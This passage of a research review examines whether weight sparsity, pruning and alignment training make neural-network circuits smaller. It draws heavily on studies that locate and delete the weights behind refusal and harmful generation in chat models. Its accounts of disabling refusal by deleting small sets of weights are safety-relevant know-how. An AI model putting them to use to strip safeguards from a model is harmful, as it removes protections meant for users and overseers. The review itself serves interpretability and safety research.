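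The sets of weights for the two abilities hardly overlap, but this adds little to the behavioural evidence because Orgad and colleagues took them from opposite ends of the same ranking, and no weight can be at both ends. These refusal weights came from the end with the most positive scores.

The pruned Llama model also mostly kept its understanding of harm after losing the ability to write harmful text. The score for its explanations of why requests were harmful fell only from 4.6 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. It still recognised every harmful request, but it also called 32% of harmless ones harmful, up from 2%. Deleting the refusal weights did more damage, lowering the explanation score to 3.0. The ability to explain harm thus seems more closely connected to refusal than to harmful generation.

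### Few weights, many layers

The evidence so far concerns the number of weights, but Orgad and colleagues also asked where they are. They deleted only the weights within a run of consecutive layers, which they call a block, and looked for a short block where this did as much damage as deleting the whole set. They first tried each half of the model and narrowed the search if a half succeeded. If neither did, they tried every block half the length of the model.

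| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 48 | 64 |
| Shortest run found for refusal | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Shortest run found for harmful generation | 16 | none up to 24 | none up to 32 |

Refusal failed after cuts to 11–16% of the layers, around the middle of the network or somewhat above it. In the transplants by Zong and colleagues, no group of four layers restored more than 13 refusals out of 100. These results are compatible because breaking one part can stop a process even if rebuilding it requires every part.

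Harmful generation had no comparable weak point. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, deleting the chosen weights from only the first half of the layers left a harmfulness score of 0.70, and deleting them from only the second half left 0.63. Deleting both sets lowered the score to 0.13. Either half could apparently make up for most of the damage to the other, so the weights do not form a single pathway that fails when one part is removed.

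A mechanism can therefore consist of few weights spread across many layers. Refusal in this experiment is close to the opposite, with many weights but only a few crucial layers. For the layer search, Orgad and colleagues found refusal weights with the earlier method of Wei and colleagues, which selects about 2,600 times as many weights as their own method does. If those weights are spread evenly over the layers, the five crucial layers of the Llama model contain roughly 400 times as many refusal weights as the whole model has harmful-generation weights.

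### Does alignment training cause the concentration?

All these models are dense, so weight sparsity cannot explain why so few weights matter so much. Orgad and colleagues suspected that the cause was alignment training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. To test this, they pruned models from before and after alignment training and measured how much they could reduce harmfulness without exceeding a fixed loss of trivia accuracy. If harmful generation shares its weights with everything else, pruning should reduce harmfulness and trivia accuracy together.

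Strictly speaking, this measures separability, not size. Alignment training could make a mechanism easier to separate without making it smaller.

When pruning was allowed to lower trivia accuracy by at most five percentage points and the answer was prefilled, it reduced harmfulness by 47.5% in the pretrained Llama model and 92.2% in the chat version. The reductions were much closer in the Qwen models, at 93% for the pretrained versions and 94–96% for the chat versions. Orgad and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data contained examples of refusal, since the pretrained models often refused or gave warnings. Model size may also matter. Among Qwen chat models, harmful generation was inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with significant side effects at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion.

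The most detailed evidence comes from OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) then rewards good results. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness within the five-point limit. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal only in the last three checkpoints.

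| OLMo-3-7B checkpoint | Prefilled answer | Prefilled answer, refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 37.1% | |
| After mid-training | 46.4% | |
| After long-context training | 70.4% | |
| After SFT | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After DPO | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| After RL | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The values in the middle column rise at every stage, beginning before alignment training. But pruning can lower harmfulness just by making a model refuse more. This happened after SFT, when pruning raised the rate of refusals and warnings from 46% to 96%. Disabling refusal removes most of that effect. Orgad and colleagues could remove much of the ability to write harmful answers only from DPO onwards.

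Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, resembles the SFT checkpoint. With a limit of ten points, pruning reduced its harmfulness by 90.4% under prefilling. With refusal disabled as well, the reduction was only 39.7%, compared with 97.0% for the Llama chat model. Learning to follow instructions therefore doesn't seem to be enough to concentrate the ability to write harmful text.

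The jump at DPO depends on how much accuracy loss is allowed. Orgad and colleagues also report results with the loss limited to 10% of each model's own accuracy. For the DPO checkpoint, which starts at 44% on the trivia test, that is 4.4 points instead of 5. Under this slightly tighter limit, the reductions were 29.2% after SFT, 36.6% after DPO and 29.3% after RL, so the jump nearly disappears. It returns under looser limits, with reductions of 38.5%, 94.1% and 95.6% at ten points. DPO probably did make harmful generation more separable, but large reductions in OLMo come with a greater loss of general ability than in the Llama and Qwen chat models, which reached 91–96% within the 10% limit.

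The checkpoints also cannot show that DPO itself caused the greater separability, because the data changed along with the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the SFT stage used about 2.2 million examples and started from a model that had already learned to write out its reasoning, while the DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs of answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that DPO made OLMo models give unsafe answers to harmful requests more often, so greater separability did not come with safer behaviour on those tests.

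### The training recipe matters

A cleaner comparison starts from the same pretrained model and changes the training method. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) does this with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, comparing SFT, a preference method called ORPO, and SFT on examples that reason about whether a request is harmful before answering it. The paper studies refusal, not harmful generation.

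In the Llama and Qwen models, the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests peaked in particular layers after SFT or ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after reasoning-based training. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning examples distribute refusal. Their results for individual blocks are more mixed. In the Llama model, one MLP block in the last layer had by far the largest effect after reasoning-based training, whereas ORPO spread the effect over many MLP blocks. So the same training can look spread out by one measure and concentrated by another, and preference training does not always concentrate refusal.

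Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a reason why ordinary safety training might concentrate refusal. Many training examples begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". For an example whose refusal starts with token r, the gradient of the loss at the model's last layer is

g = Wp − w_r

where w_r is the vector that the model uses to score token r, and Wp is the average of all such vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal starts with the same token, every example contributes the same −w_r and pushes the activations in a similar direction.

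Labunets measures the number of directions in the training targets by stable rank, which is 1 when all examples point the same way and grows as they spread more evenly over different directions. For the first tokens of the refusals, stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token. If 80% of refusals start with the same token, it is 1.25, and with ten equally common openings it is 10. The formula covers only the training targets, and later steps can weaken the effect. In experiments on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, however, more varied openings went with less concentrated changes in activations, and erasing a single direction then suppressed refusal less effectively.

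A sparse model and its dense counterpart therefore need matching safety data too, down to the wording of the refusals.

### A refusal circuit before alignment

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report compact refusal circuits in models that have only been pretrained, which seems to contradict the idea that alignment training is the cause. They searched only MLP neurons, using trained on-off switches as in *SafeSeek*, and chose the switches so that the neurons outside the circuit would produce harmful answers.

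The resulting circuits contained less than 1% of the neurons. In one test, the pretrained Llama-3-8B model refused 48% of harmful requests, its circuit alone refused 100%, and the rest of the model refused none. In a second test, disabling the circuit cut refusals from 55% to zero, while disabling the same number of random neurons cut them only to 38%. Disabling random neurons was a bigger problem in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it cut refusals from 61% to 23%. The third model, Mistral, is weak evidence about pretraining because the appendix lists the instruction-tuned version for both extracting and disabling the circuit.

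A circuit that refuses everything does not closely reproduce the behaviour of a model that refuses half the time. Switches trained on examples of refusal may assemble a mechanism from available parts as well as uncover one that the model uses. Repeated searches at a single checkpoint also found different circuits, which overlapped by 26% on average. Chance would produce less than 1% overlap between sets of this size, but 26% is still too little to identify any one of them as the refusal circuit.

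The circuit's neurons do differ from random ones, though. Yu, Huang and colleagues restricted later safety training to the circuit and, for comparison, trained an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Over four runs, harmful requests succeeded against the Llama model 5.5% of the time after training the circuit and 20.3% after training the random neurons. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction. Pretraining therefore seems to leave the model with parts that alignment training can build on.

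Both findings can be right. SafeEvo concerns refusal, while the strongest evidence from Orgad and colleagues concerns the ability to write harmful text, which remains when refusal is disabled. A weak refusal mechanism could exist before alignment training, which could then strengthen it and also make harmful generation easier to separate from other abilities. The two papers conflict only where Orgad and colleagues suggest that alignment training creates the refusal mechanism. The view that training strengthens an existing mechanism fits the evidence better, including their own finding that pretrained models sometimes refuse.

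SafeEvo does not settle whether alignment training makes refusal itself more compact. Yu, Huang and colleagues tracked circuits over the first part of safety training and found that the overlap between successive circuits fell from 98% to 78%. The circuits' components therefore changed, but overlap does not measure whether the circuits shrank. Measuring that would require finding, before and after alignment, the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's own pattern of refusals equally well.

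## Does training a model with sparse weights shrink its circuits?

Gao and colleagues varied weight sparsity itself, which no refusal study has yet done. They looked for the smallest circuit behind each of 20 simple coding choices in small transformers trained with either sparse or dense weights. Their 16-fold difference in edges comes from comparing circuits in a sparse and a dense model with similar pretraining loss (average error in predicting the next token).

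### Training under a limit

The sparse models start out dense. In each training step, an ordinary optimiser first adjusts every weight, including any that are at zero. The training program then cuts each weight matrix W back to its K largest entries by absolute value:

new W = the K largest entries of (W + ΔW)

Here ΔW is the optimiser's adjustment. A deleted weight returns if its adjustment is large enough to displace a surviving weight, so the network's connections can keep changing during training. K falls steadily to its final value over the first half of training, or the first 80% in the largest and sparsest models. The program keeps at least four nonzero weights in each neuron and attention channel, which reduces the number of neurons that go permanently dead.

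Other design choices make these models simpler. Only the largest quarter of the activations at each type of node stay nonzero, so the activations are sparse as well as the weights. A dense table that feeds directly into the output records which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs. The training data is also simple. Language models generated all of it, and 10 billion of its 35 billion tokens are deliberately repetitive code.

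### Finding the smallest circuit

In each of the 20 tasks, the model chooses between two continuations. In one task, it must continue a variable name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string. In another, it must tell from a file's name whether the program should open the file for reading or writing.

To extract a circuit, Gao and colleagues gave every node a switch. Switching a node off mean-ablates it, using its average over the pretraining data. They trained the switches to minimise

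task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c sets the price of keeping a node. An on-off switch gives training no slope to follow, so they substituted the slope of a smooth curve. They then searched for the number of nodes that just reached a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. (Guessing between two options gives a loss of 0.69.) A switch has the same setting for every prompt and every token, so a single circuit has to handle the whole task.

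This search makes the circuits sufficient by design, although Gao and colleagues also adjusted the scale and offset of each circuit's final scores to correct its confidence. The search does not guarantee that the circuits are necessary, but performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuits.

The 16-fold reduction is in edges, and some of it may follow automatically from having fewer nonzero weights. The switches act on nodes, and every nonzero weight between two surviving nodes counts as an edge, whether or not it does anything useful. Suppose a circuit has ten channels feeding ten neurons. In a dense model, that makes 100 edges. If each neuron in a sparse model connects to only two of those channels, the same 20 nodes have 20 edges. The sparse circuit is easier to read because it has fewer connections to explain, but the behaviour still uses just as many neurons. The reduction in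 nodes could therefore be well below 16-fold.

The ratio also depends on how the circuits are found. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits with trained switches than with a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effect. Better searches might shrink the dense circuits further. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement in an ordinary dense model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces Gao and colleagues' main results but questions whether the circuits match the full models' computations.

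### How the quotation-mark circuit works

The 12-node circuit that closes a Python string does so almost perfectly and is small enough for a reader to follow every step.

Its two neurons, a detector and a classifier, read the opening mark. The detector activates positively for either kind of mark, while the classifier's activation is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Each writes its result to the residual stream at the position of the opening mark.

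The model needs that information at the end of the string, so an attention head has to move it there. An attention head computes a query q for the current token, and a key k and a value v for that token and each earlier one. It then averages the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query:

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ)

In this circuit, the detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value. The query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the token with a large key, which is the opening mark. Suppose, with invented figures, that q·k is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at the 19 other tokens. The opening mark then receives exp(6) / (exp(6) + 19), or about 95%, of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other values are zero, the head outputs about +0.95 or −0.95, and the sign is enough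 to choose the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues checked that the query is constant by replacing it with a fixed number across the whole pretraining distribution. This raised the loss less than a fifth as much as setting the query to zero did. They also found that some of the nodes respond to a single thing throughout the pretraining data, but others do not.

The quotation-mark circuit is one of three that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple. Another of the three tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, in two attention steps. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets its type. When the name appears again later, a second head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type. The seven attention channels involved have 100 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the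 main parts of the quotation-mark circuit, even though the task is only a choice between two tokens. Gao and colleagues think this circuit might be hard to understand without examples of the task.

### Why sparse weights favour small circuits

A dense network can spread a concept over many channels without adding weights, because the weights that read and write those channels already exist. When nonzero weights are limited, spreading a concept leaves fewer of them for everything else. A neuron needs 100 weights to read in full a concept spread over 100 channels, but only one if the concept has its own channel. A network with few nonzero weights will therefore fit the data better if it gives each concept its own channel wherever it can.

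Weight sparsity also removes interference weights, which are connections that only pass on noise from shared channels. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* presents this as the big advantage of weight sparsity, since a weight of exactly zero can't carry interference.

Small circuits also require a network with enough channels. When Gao and colleagues widened a model without changing its number of nonzero weights, it predicted text better and its circuits became smaller. The wider model has many more possible positions for the same number of connections.

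Some evidence suggests that individual weights also become more specialised. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that an interpretation of a weight's role held up on new text for about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with about 1% in a dense model of similar size. Even among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, only about a quarter had an interpretation that held up.

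### Smaller circuits or a better model

Setting more of a model's weights to zero, while keeping the total number of weights fixed, makes its circuits smaller but its text predictions worse. A weak model might have small circuits because it has learned cruder rules, so Gao and colleagues compared models with similar pretraining loss. Longer training improved the sparse models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

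Widening a model eases the trade-off but requires much more computation. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability. According to Barez and colleagues, keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights also remains difficult. The chat models in the refusal studies have billions of nonzero weights.

### Making a finished model's attention sparse

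Starting from an existing dense model avoids most of that expense. Draye, Lei and colleagues did this with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and OLMo (7 billion) in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025). Their method makes attention sparse but leaves almost all of the weights nonzero. In their study, an edge is a link through which one attention head passes information from one token to another.

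They put a gate on every such link. The gate between tokens i and j opens with probability

p = σ(qᵢ·kⱼ)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Further training then reduces the expected number of open gates, subject to a ceiling on the model's prediction loss. Whenever the loss is below the ceiling, the pressure to close gates increases, and when the loss goes above it, the pressure eases. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention edges and OLMo 0.44%, while their losses rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 and from 2.25 to about 2.29.

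Draye and colleagues then ranked the heads and edges by their effect on several standard tasks, and kept just enough of the highest-ranked ones to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. In one task, GPT-2 had to copy the next letter of a repeated sequence. The dense model needed 61 heads and the sparse one needed 9. Across the other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

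The fall in the number of edges is weaker evidence of concentration than it seems, because training had already cut the total number of active edges by a factor of more than 200 in both models. The circuits shrank less than the attention pattern as a whole, so they took up a larger share of the remaining edges. The number of heads is better evidence, because all the heads remained available.

The training also changed which heads and edges made up the circuits. The most important heads in the dense and sparse versions of GPT-2 overlapped by about 40–50%. Whether that is more than chance depends on how many heads are in each set. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random sets of ten would overlap by about 7% and two random sets of 60 by about 42%. For edges, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues conclude that the training partly reorganised the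 computation instead of just removing unimportant links. This seems right for the edges, although the margin over chance is small. An auditor therefore couldn't assume that a circuit found in the sparse version is the one the original model uses.

### Rewriting dense weights as sparse ones

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, stay closer to the original model. They approximate a dense weight matrix W by the product of two sparse ones:

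W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B define one intermediate unit. The unit connects to a few inputs through A and a few outputs through B, so researchers can switch it on or off like a neuron. The fitting procedure chooses A and B to reproduce the original matrix's outputs on sample text, within a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries.

Yan and colleagues first replaced a single MLP matrix at a time, in GPT-2 and in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. They compared this with two other methods that train a substitute for part of a dense model. When the replacements predicted text about equally well, the circuits made of sparse units were as sufficient and necessary with fewer edges. Exact factorisations of the same GPT-2 matrix into two dense matrices needed more edges, so splitting the matrix was not enough by itself to produce the smaller circuits. As with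 Gao and colleagues' figure, part of this advantage is automatic, because every unit in a dense factorisation connects to every input and output.

This method leaves the original network unchanged and only describes it in new units, so it doesn't show that sparsity changes how a model learns. The result does support the possibility that a dense model's mechanism looks scattered over neurons but is more compact in other coordinates.

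Yan and colleagues also tested a model trained with sparse weights in the style of Gao and colleagues. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, fine-tuned the nonzero entries, and compared the result with a sparse-trained model that had the same number of nonzero weights and almost the same loss (3.45, against 3.44). The two models were broadly comparable on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuit either barely lowered its score or raised it, so the circuit failed the necessity test.

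I would not treat this as a failed replication. The sparse-trained model kept about 32% of its weights, compared with as little as 0.1% in Gao and colleagues' models, and it had no activation sparsity. Yan and colleagues also chose the circuits by ranking units by their estimated effect, the kind of search that Gao and colleagues found much worse than training the switches. But the result does suggest that moderate weight sparsity does not guarantee a circuit that is easy to isolate.

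### Does sparsity keep different tasks apart?

A circuit can be small and still share most of its parts with other circuits. *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) studies this sharing in networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons. Each network received two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and learned to compute a+b, ab, a², b² and a(a+b) at the same time.

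A penalty during training made the weights sparse. The L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, pulls large and small weights towards zero equally strongly, so it can make an unimportant weight exactly zero. The L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and its pull weakens as a weight shrinks, which leaves many weights small but nonzero.

To find the weights behind each calculation, Shi, Ouyang and Qian zeroed every weight in turn and measured the change in each answer. For a given calculation, they kept the quarter of each matrix's weights with the largest effects, minus any with almost no effect, and zeroed the rest. When the model was trained without a penalty, the selected weights only partly preserved the calculation. With a strong L1 penalty, a much smaller set preserved nearly all of it, and performance on the other calculations fell. An L2 penalty of the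 same nominal strength left larger sets that worked less well.

The smaller sets are partly a by-product of the penalty, because a network where few weights have any effect can't have many important ones. A separate, more informative score measures how far each selected weight's influence is limited to one calculation. With the penalty, the weights in the deeper layers became more specialised as well as fewer. At the end of training, the median score in the deepest hidden layer was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 with a weak L1 penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. The first layer changed much less and still served several calculations.

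Each calculation had its own set of outputs, which helped these networks separate their tasks. A language model uses the same outputs to refuse a request as to answer it. Shi, Ouyang and Qian also found task-specific sets of weights in a tiny transformer, but they varied the strength and type of the penalty only in the simpler networks. If their result carried over to a chat model, the early layers might process every request in much the same way, while the later layers might have a more separate mechanism for refusing.

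### Would refusal shrink too?

None of these experiments involves refusal. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study comparing the refusal circuit of a safety-trained weight-sparse model with that of a matched dense model. The strongest result on circuit size comes from models trained only to continue Python code, on tasks that required choosing between two tokens.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, came closest to the training such a test would need. They trained transformers with 416 million weight positions to predict the next step of short logical proofs, holding between 0% and 90% of the weights at zero. After supervised training, they used reinforcement learning. Weight-sparse models can therefore be trained further with the kinds of methods developers use for safety, at least on a narrow task.

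The comparison between dense and sparse circuits was less conclusive. Sheng and Fu grouped the circuits' connections by layer and type, and measured overlap as the number of groups in both circuits divided by the number in either. The overlap between the dense model and one that was 75% sparse was 0.16, about what would be expected by chance. The overlap in attention heads was 0.67, but many heads had tied scores, and it fell to 0.03 when they broke the ties at random. Low overlap between particular heads doesn't mean much, because different heads can do the same job in two separately trained networks. Sheng and Fu's results on circuit size are averaged over all the sparsity levels, so they don't provide a second estimate of the 16-fold effect.

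Sheng and Fu's most relevant finding for refusal is that reinforcement learning added parts to some circuits. In the models that improved most on proofs combining several rules, the circuits for those proofs had parts that were absent from the circuits for the separate rules. Disabling these parts in a 75% sparse model reduced accuracy on the five kinds of combined proof from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99%. Safety training might similarly add a distinct set of parts to a sparse model. But the dense models went through the same training, so the finding is not evidence that sparsity makes the additions distinct.

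The main reason to expect refusal circuits to shrink is that sparse training limits the connections available for any behaviour a network learns. This applies most clearly to the decision to refuse. A dense model already passes that decision through something close to a single direction, but Siu and colleagues needed about half of the residual stream's channels to carry most of its effect. In a sparse model, each block would have few weights for writing or reading the signal, so the signal should settle on far fewer channels. Researchers could test this prediction without finding the whole circuit. *SafeEvo*, by Yu and colleagues, reports compact refusal circuits in models with no alignment training, which also suggests that pretraining supplies some of the parts. Sparse pretraining might supply them in a tidier form.

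Recognising harm is much harder than any task Gao and colleagues studied. The answer in the quotation-mark task depends on a single token, whereas whether a request is harmful can depend on the meaning of a whole conversation and on knowledge of chemistry, law or human motives. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviours in more capable models to have extremely large and complicated circuits, even if their method scales well. In response to their announcement of the paper, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to the circuits for a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Such a circuit could still be too large to read even if sparsity made it 16 times smaller.

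Training with sparse weights may or may not reduce redundancy. Backup routes need extra nonzero weights, so limiting those weights should discourage them. But safety training covers many phrasings of the same harmful request, and a model may need several partly independent detectors to catch them all. Even under the limit, Gao and colleagues' models had some duplication, including a near-copy of part of the bracket-counting circuit.

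How developers treat the zeroed weights during safety training would also matter. If they keep those weights at zero, the model has to build refusal from connections it learned for other purposes, which might spread the changes over many existing circuits. If they let the pattern of zeros change, as Gao and colleagues do in pretraining, the model can form new connections for refusal but may lose others it needs.

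A small sparse model could also have a misleadingly small refusal circuit. With only tens of millions of nonzero weights, it might learn to refuse whenever a request contains words such as "bomb", which would take only a tiny circuit. A fair comparison would therefore need a dense model that refuses harmful requests equally well, including those without alarming words, and answers harmless questions containing such words equally often. This may be hard to achieve. When Sheng and Fu trained their models on proofs in more varied formats, accuracy after supervised training fell, especially in the 75% sparse model.

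I expect sparse training to shrink the part of the circuit that produces the decision to refuse, because that stage resembles the tasks on which the method already works. I am much less confident that it would shrink the part that detects harm, which is probably most of the circuit.

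## Does pruning a trained model shrink its circuits?

Pruning a finished model takes far less compute than training a sparse one from scratch. If it also produced small circuits, developers could make an existing chat model easier to interpret by deleting most of its weights. Zhang tested the idea on image classifiers, and it failed because the circuits behind individual image classes had far fewer weights after pruning but no fewer nodes.

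The main experiments used DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang set 70% or 90% of its weights to zero, using either Wanda or magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. Two more passes through the training images then repaired part of the damage. Both methods delete single weights and leave the neurons and attention heads in place, so a circuit automatically loses weights but loses nodes only if the model comes to rely on fewer of them.

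For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched 74,160 nodes for a small set that reproduces the model's decisions about whether a photograph belongs to that class. Zhang selected the nodes using trained on-off switches, as Gao and colleagues had done.

### Making the circuits comparable

The repair stage trains the model further, which could change its circuits even if pruning had no effect. Zhang therefore gave an unpruned copy of the model the same extra training, so any difference between this copy and the pruned models comes from pruning.

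To compare only circuits that reproduce their models equally well, Zhang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the share of images on which the circuit and the model agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a model labels 20 of 100 images as alligators. A circuit that never answers "alligator" agrees with the model on 80 of them, but its κ is zero. Correcting for chance matters for the models with 90% of their weights removed, because they rarely predict any given class. For each class, Zhang found the lowest κ among the models' circuits and trimmed the other circuits until their κ matched it. This shrank the original model's alligator circuit from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

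The last problem comes from LayerNorm, a step before each block that divides the activations by their spread. When the search fixes most nodes at their averages, the spread falls, so LayerNorm amplifies whatever is left. If the spread falls from 10 to 2, the surviving signals become five times as strong, and a few nodes can stand in for many. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* had found this loophole in Gao and colleagues' method. When its author fixed the scale at the full model's value, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. Zhang closed the loophole by never letting LayerNorm divide by less than it does in the full model:

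divisor = max(spread in the full model, spread in the circuit)

Without this limit, the comparison would have favoured pruning. Removing the limit from the finished circuits lowered the average κ from 0.78 to 0.63 in the original model, but only from 0.74 to 0.70 in the model with 90% of its weights pruned.

Zhang matched the circuits to each model's own decisions because circuits trained on the correct labels can learn rules that the model doesn't use. When Zhang assigned one class's label to photographs of an unrelated class, the search still found circuits that followed this false rule with 92.9% accuracy.

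### Fewer weights, slightly more nodes

The table shows the results for Wanda pruning followed by ordinary training on labelled images.

| | Original | Extra training, no pruning | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Weights in a circuit, relative to the original | 1 | not reported | about 1/3 | about 1/9 |
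| Circuit's share of surviving weights | 22.8% | not reported | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Circuit's share of nodes | 15.0% | 0.24 points above the original | 15.8% | 15.8% |

The modularity gap measures how cleanly the weights split into groups. Zhang divided the units of each MLP block into 12 groups with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them, then added up the share of each group's connection strength that leads outside it. The gap is how far this total falls below the total for randomly shuffled weights. A gap of 0.54 means that, on average, the share of a group's connection strength that stays inside it is about 4.5 percentage points higher than it would be by chance. Most of the increase at 70% sparsity reflects which weights pruning removed, since the gap is only 0.33 when the shuffles leave the zeros in place.

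Pruning made the weights more modular, but it did not shrink the class circuits or reduce their overlap. Across both levels of sparsity and two ways of repairing the model, the pruned circuits had roughly 420 to 620 more nodes than the original's 11,100 or so, an increase of 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points in their share of all nodes. Nodes that appear in at least 90% of the class circuits made up 17.7% of an average circuit in the original model, 18.4% after 70% pruning and 19.7% after 90%. Deleting one class without damaging the others would therefore be no easier.

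Extra training explains a little of the growth. In a separate comparison, extra training alone added 0.24 points, and pruning 70% of the weights added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning enlarged the circuits by 2.12 points, more than twice as much as Wanda did.

The evidence that pruning did not shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarged them. None of the checks produced a clear reduction, but the average differences are small, and about a third of the classes had smaller circuits after pruning. Without the LayerNorm limit, the pruned circuits were slightly smaller than the original's, though the difference was within the margin of error. Mean ablation may also make pruned circuits look too large, because pruned models are fragile. When a random 10% of nodes were fixed at their averages, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% pruned model kept 50%, and the 90%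 pruned model kept 2%. When Zhang instead replaced the disabled nodes' activations with ones from other photographs, the circuits were still larger at 70% sparsity, but the difference at 90% was no longer distinguishable from noise.

The absolute circuit sizes mean much less than the differences between them, because the sizes depend on the penalty for keeping a node. When Zhang quadrupled that penalty, the original model's circuits fell from 20.6% of the nodes to 7.5%. So 15% is a baseline for comparison and doesn't measure the true size of the mechanism.

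### Putting the deleted weights back

Counting the nodes in a circuit helps explain how the model recognises an alligator only if the search didn't pick those nodes arbitrarily. To test this, Zhang started with a model that had lost 70% of its weights to pruning and received no repair. For each class, Zhang restored the deleted weights inside the class's original circuit, up to a fixed number, and left the rest of the model pruned. Zhang then measured how much of the fall in the class's log-probability this reversed.

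Restoring weights inside a class's own circuit reversed 93% of the damage from Wanda, summed over all classes, and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes reversed at most 42%. Pruning had cut accuracy on alligators, the worst-hit class, from 92% to 48%, and restoring weights in that class's circuit brought it back to 92%. The restored weights were only about 4% of those in the model's blocks.

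Zhang also tested whether the circuits simply contain the weights that matter most to everything. The test restored weights from outside the circuit that exactly matched the circuit's own in number, layer and the score that Wanda uses to rank weights. Restoring these reversed 8% of the damage, compared with 94% for the circuit's own weights. Restoring weights chosen by importance scores calculated separately for each class reversed more than 8%, but at most 65%.

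The circuits therefore contain much of what each class depends on, which makes their failure to shrink more meaningful. But they are not the only possible circuits. Two searches of the same model found sets of nodes of similar size, but only 65% of the nodes found by either search were found by both. The restoration test also covers only circuits from the original model, so it does not confirm that the circuits found after pruning are equally good.

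### Why sparse training might give a different result

Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparsity, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. Training a model with limited connections favours using few nodes for each task. Wanda and magnitude pruning do not, because they rank weights without regard to which class each weight serves.

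The contrast with sparse training is less sharp than the headline figures suggest. Gao and colleagues' 16-fold reduction is in edges, and by a similar count the circuits in Zhang's most heavily pruned models are nine times smaller. The hypothesis, however, requires a difference in the number of nodes. The post on unfaithful circuits provides some evidence of one. On two language tasks, the sparse-trained models had circuits with fewer nodes than the dense model's, but on a third task only some of them did. That comparison did not close the LayerNorm loophole, and the post leaves open whether the advantage would survive a stricter search.

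Gao and colleagues' models are pruned in a sense, since they start dense. But they get much more training than Zhang's while the limit tightens, and a deleted weight can return. Zhang's repair stage was short and kept every deleted weight at zero. Circuit size may therefore depend on how much chance a model gets to reorganise, not on whether it was ever dense. Draye and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since further training shrank the circuits of finished dense models, although it made their attention sparse rather than their weights.

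Smaller circuits do not always require reorganisation. Yan and colleagues found them by rewriting a dense model's matrices in new, sparsely connected units. They could build circuits even from units produced using only the weights, with no sample text. Zhang's explanation is that pruning keeps the original units while this method creates new ones.

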